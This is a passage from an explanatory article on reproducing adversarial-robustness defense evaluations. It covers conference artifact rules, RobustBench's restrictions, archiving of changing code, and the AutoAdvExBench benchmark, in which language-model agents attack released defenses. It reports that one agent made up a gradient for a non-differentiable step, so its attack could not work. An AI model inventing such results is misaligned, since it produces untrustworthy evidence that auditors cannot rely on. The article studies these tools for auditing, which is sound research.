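| IEEE S&P 2027 | No, but strongly encouraged | After acceptance | Only if the authors ask |
| NDSS 2027 | No | After conditional acceptance | Only if the authors ask |

For 2027, USENIX gives authors three days after the paper deadline to upload their artifacts, and they can't change them afterwards. Reviewers can look at the code while judging the paper, although the rules don't appear to require it. If the artifacts can be public, USENIX accepts the paper only on condition that the authors publish them. NDSS and IEEE S&P leave the choice to authors, so a defense like Sabre could still appear there without public code.

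USENIX has also stopped taking replication papers for 2027, so someone who reruns a published defense and finds a bug may have one fewer place to report it.

Machine learning conferences rely more on what authors report about their own work. According to Keita and Homan, NeurIPS requires a checklist on which authors confirm that they disclosed details such as training settings, error bars and computing resources, and ICML has adopted similar guidelines. In 2024, NeurIPS tried out a language model that compared authors' checklist answers with the text of their papers. This can catch a missing error bar but not an incorrect one, and an author who doesn't know about a bug can answer every question honestly without revealing it.

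### Shared model collections

Artifact review leaves a paper's evaluation code in place, but shared collections of trained models replace much of it. The best known is RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues started in 2020. Researchers contribute a model's weights and the code that defines it, and a common program loads the test images, runs AutoAttack and computes the score.

A shared evaluation program prevents many of the errors that occur when each team writes its own. It tests every model with the same perturbation budget on the same pixel scale and combines the attacks image by image. It can also put every model in inference mode, which might have prevented the batch normalization error in Sarkar and colleagues' evaluation. Anyone can download the weights and try new attacks on the same models, and the leaderboard can list a lower robust accuracy when an attack succeeds.

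The contributors still write the model's code, however, and a model that gives AutoAttack misleading gradients can score too well. To limit this problem, RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices when classifying an image, and models that run an optimization loop for each input.

These restrictions make the scores more trustworthy, but they exclude many of the defenses that most need an independent check. The rounding in Sabre's third release would violate the rule on zero gradients, and diffusion-based purifiers such as DiffPure violate the rule on random choices. *AutoAdvExBench* cites a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues that broke nine defenses designed to adapt to each input at test time. Such defenses often violate the rule on optimization loops. Researchers whose defense is excluded have to write their own evaluation, usually with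 a more complicated attack than a standard model would need.

### Code that changes after publication

Code often changes after a paper appears. Sabre released four versions, and DeepSec restructured its entire platform after Carlini's critique. A correction is welcome, but if it overwrites the old code, nobody can confirm what the critic tested. An ordinary GitHub link leads to the newest version, or to nothing if the owner deletes the repository. Olszewski and colleagues found 56 broken links to code in their 2025 study, and more than half belonged to papers from the previous four years.

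For its 2026 conference, USENIX required code to be in a permanent archive such as Zenodo and did not accept GitHub. A committee checked that the public copy matched the one authors had submitted with the paper. Earlier USENIX committees accepted GitHub, according to secartifacts, a website about artifact review at security conferences. IEEE S&P also requires a permanent copy for its badges, but authors can first improve the code in response to the committee's comments. The archived version may then differ from the one that produced the paper's numbers.

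Mirkovic and Balenson (2026), in *Living Artifacts*, argue that conferences should put more effort into code that stays easy to run and that other teams can extend. This would address outdated libraries. It doesn't conflict with archiving as long as the original version stays available alongside newer ones.

Even archiving the code doesn't prove that it produced the published numbers. Keita and Homan propose that a separate program observe each experiment and record a digital fingerprint of the code, its settings and its output. An independent service would sign the record so that authors couldn't alter it later. The service would also log how many times they ran the experiment under observation, which would make it harder to hide unfavourable runs, although authors could still run experiments without the observer.

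Such a record might have settled part of the dispute over Sabre, whose authors said that the first release was incomplete. If they had kept the original code, its fingerprint would show whether the rounding step was there from the start. But an evaluation with a bug would have an equally valid signature. Keita and Homan have built a tool for this, so they have an interest in conferences adopting the idea.

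Releasing the right files would help critics more directly:

| File | What an outsider can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code | Whether a bug weakened the attack | The speech detector, where Tramèr and colleagues couldn't confirm a suspected bug |
| Trained weights | Clean accuracy, and new attacks on the same model | AI-Guardian, where only the official models could confirm the break |
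| Numbered code version | Whether the critic and the authors tested the same defense | Sabre's four releases |
| Saved adversarial images | Budget, valid pixel values and final labels | The first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which exceeded its budget |
| Result for each image | Which images counted, and how attacks combine | DeepSec, which compared attacks on different sets of images |
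| Exact library versions | Whether the code still behaves as it did | The many defenses that *AutoAdvExBench* couldn't run |

Saved adversarial images are especially useful when a defense's critics release them. Anyone can then measure how far the images are from the originals and run the defense on them, without computing a gradient or understanding the attack. The files are also small. A set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about 31 megabytes at one byte per colour value, or four times that if stored as unrounded 32-bit values.

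Images saved from a defense's original evaluation are weaker evidence than its code. They can reveal that the attack barely changed its inputs or used only a quarter of its perturbation budget. But even if the images stay within the budget and the model classifies them correctly, the attack may have missed others within the budget that would fool it.

When a critic reports a bug, the authors should keep the old version public, describe what they changed and rerun the affected experiments. The critic should name the version tested and send the adversarial images with the report. The team that attacked Ensemble Everything Everywhere did much of this when it corrected its own code.

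### Language models that attack released code

If language models could attack defenses on their own, far more released code might get an independent check. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether they can. An agent, a language model that can write and run programs, receives a defense's code and 1,000 images. It must return altered images within the budget, and a separate script scores them. The preprint counts an attack as successful if the defense's accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

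The benchmark has two parts. One consists of real research code. The other has simplified versions of published defenses from a course that teaches people to evaluate robustness. The version that *AutoAdvExBench* published at ICML in July 2025 reports these success rates:

| Attacker | Course exercises | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
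| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Anthropic developed both Claude models. Opus 4 did only slightly better than the older model on the exercises but more than twice as well on real code, so results on tidy exercises are weak evidence of how useful an agent is to an auditor.

The paper attributes the gap between the columns to the difficulty of working with real code, but some of it may come from defenses that are partly robust. An adversarially trained model, for example, may keep more than half of its clean accuracy even under expert attack. If the real set includes a few such defenses, even a perfect attacker wouldn't score 100%.

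The preprint breaks down the results for another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 51 implementations of real defenses:

| Stage completed | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Succeed with FGSM | 13 |
| Succeed with PGD | 11 |

In half of the 40 failures, the agent never got a defense working so that it could attack it. None of the models in the preprint broke any of the 16 defenses written for version 1 of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. The researchers who built the benchmark had also failed in many of their attempts to run released code, because it relied on old libraries.

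The agents also made the kind of mistakes they would need to find. One agent made up a gradient for a step that had no usable one, basing it only on the sum of the input pixels. An attack that follows this gradient will fail on almost any model, so an agent's failure to break a defense is not evidence of robustness. A successful attack is easy to confirm from the images it returns.

Attacks by the agents in the preprint cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. At the higher price, attacking all 211 defenses with public code would cost less than $800, if the code ran. The evidence dates from July 2025, and no results with 2026 models seem to have appeared. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so current ones would probably succeed more often.

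Agents in the benchmark have to break a defense, but they don't have to find the mistake in its evaluation. A successful agent may only have used a stronger attack, as Carlini did in his recording. To identify a bug, the agent would also have to correct the original evaluation code and show how much the result changed.

Other tools help with earlier parts of an audit. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that installs and runs the code of security papers. It did this on its own for 28% of the artifacts that people had been able to run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes another agent, Artisan, that writes scripts to reproduce a paper's results and checks that they work, but a faithful script will also reproduce any bug in the original evaluation.

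Heye and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize common flaws in a study's design, such as unrepresentative data or tests run only in the laboratory. They report that it detects seven such flaws with an F1 score above 92% (F1 accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms). The data came from only 30 papers, so the score is uncertain. The classifier analyzes the paper, not the code, so it would miss a wrong sign in a gradient or a batch normalization layer left in training mode.
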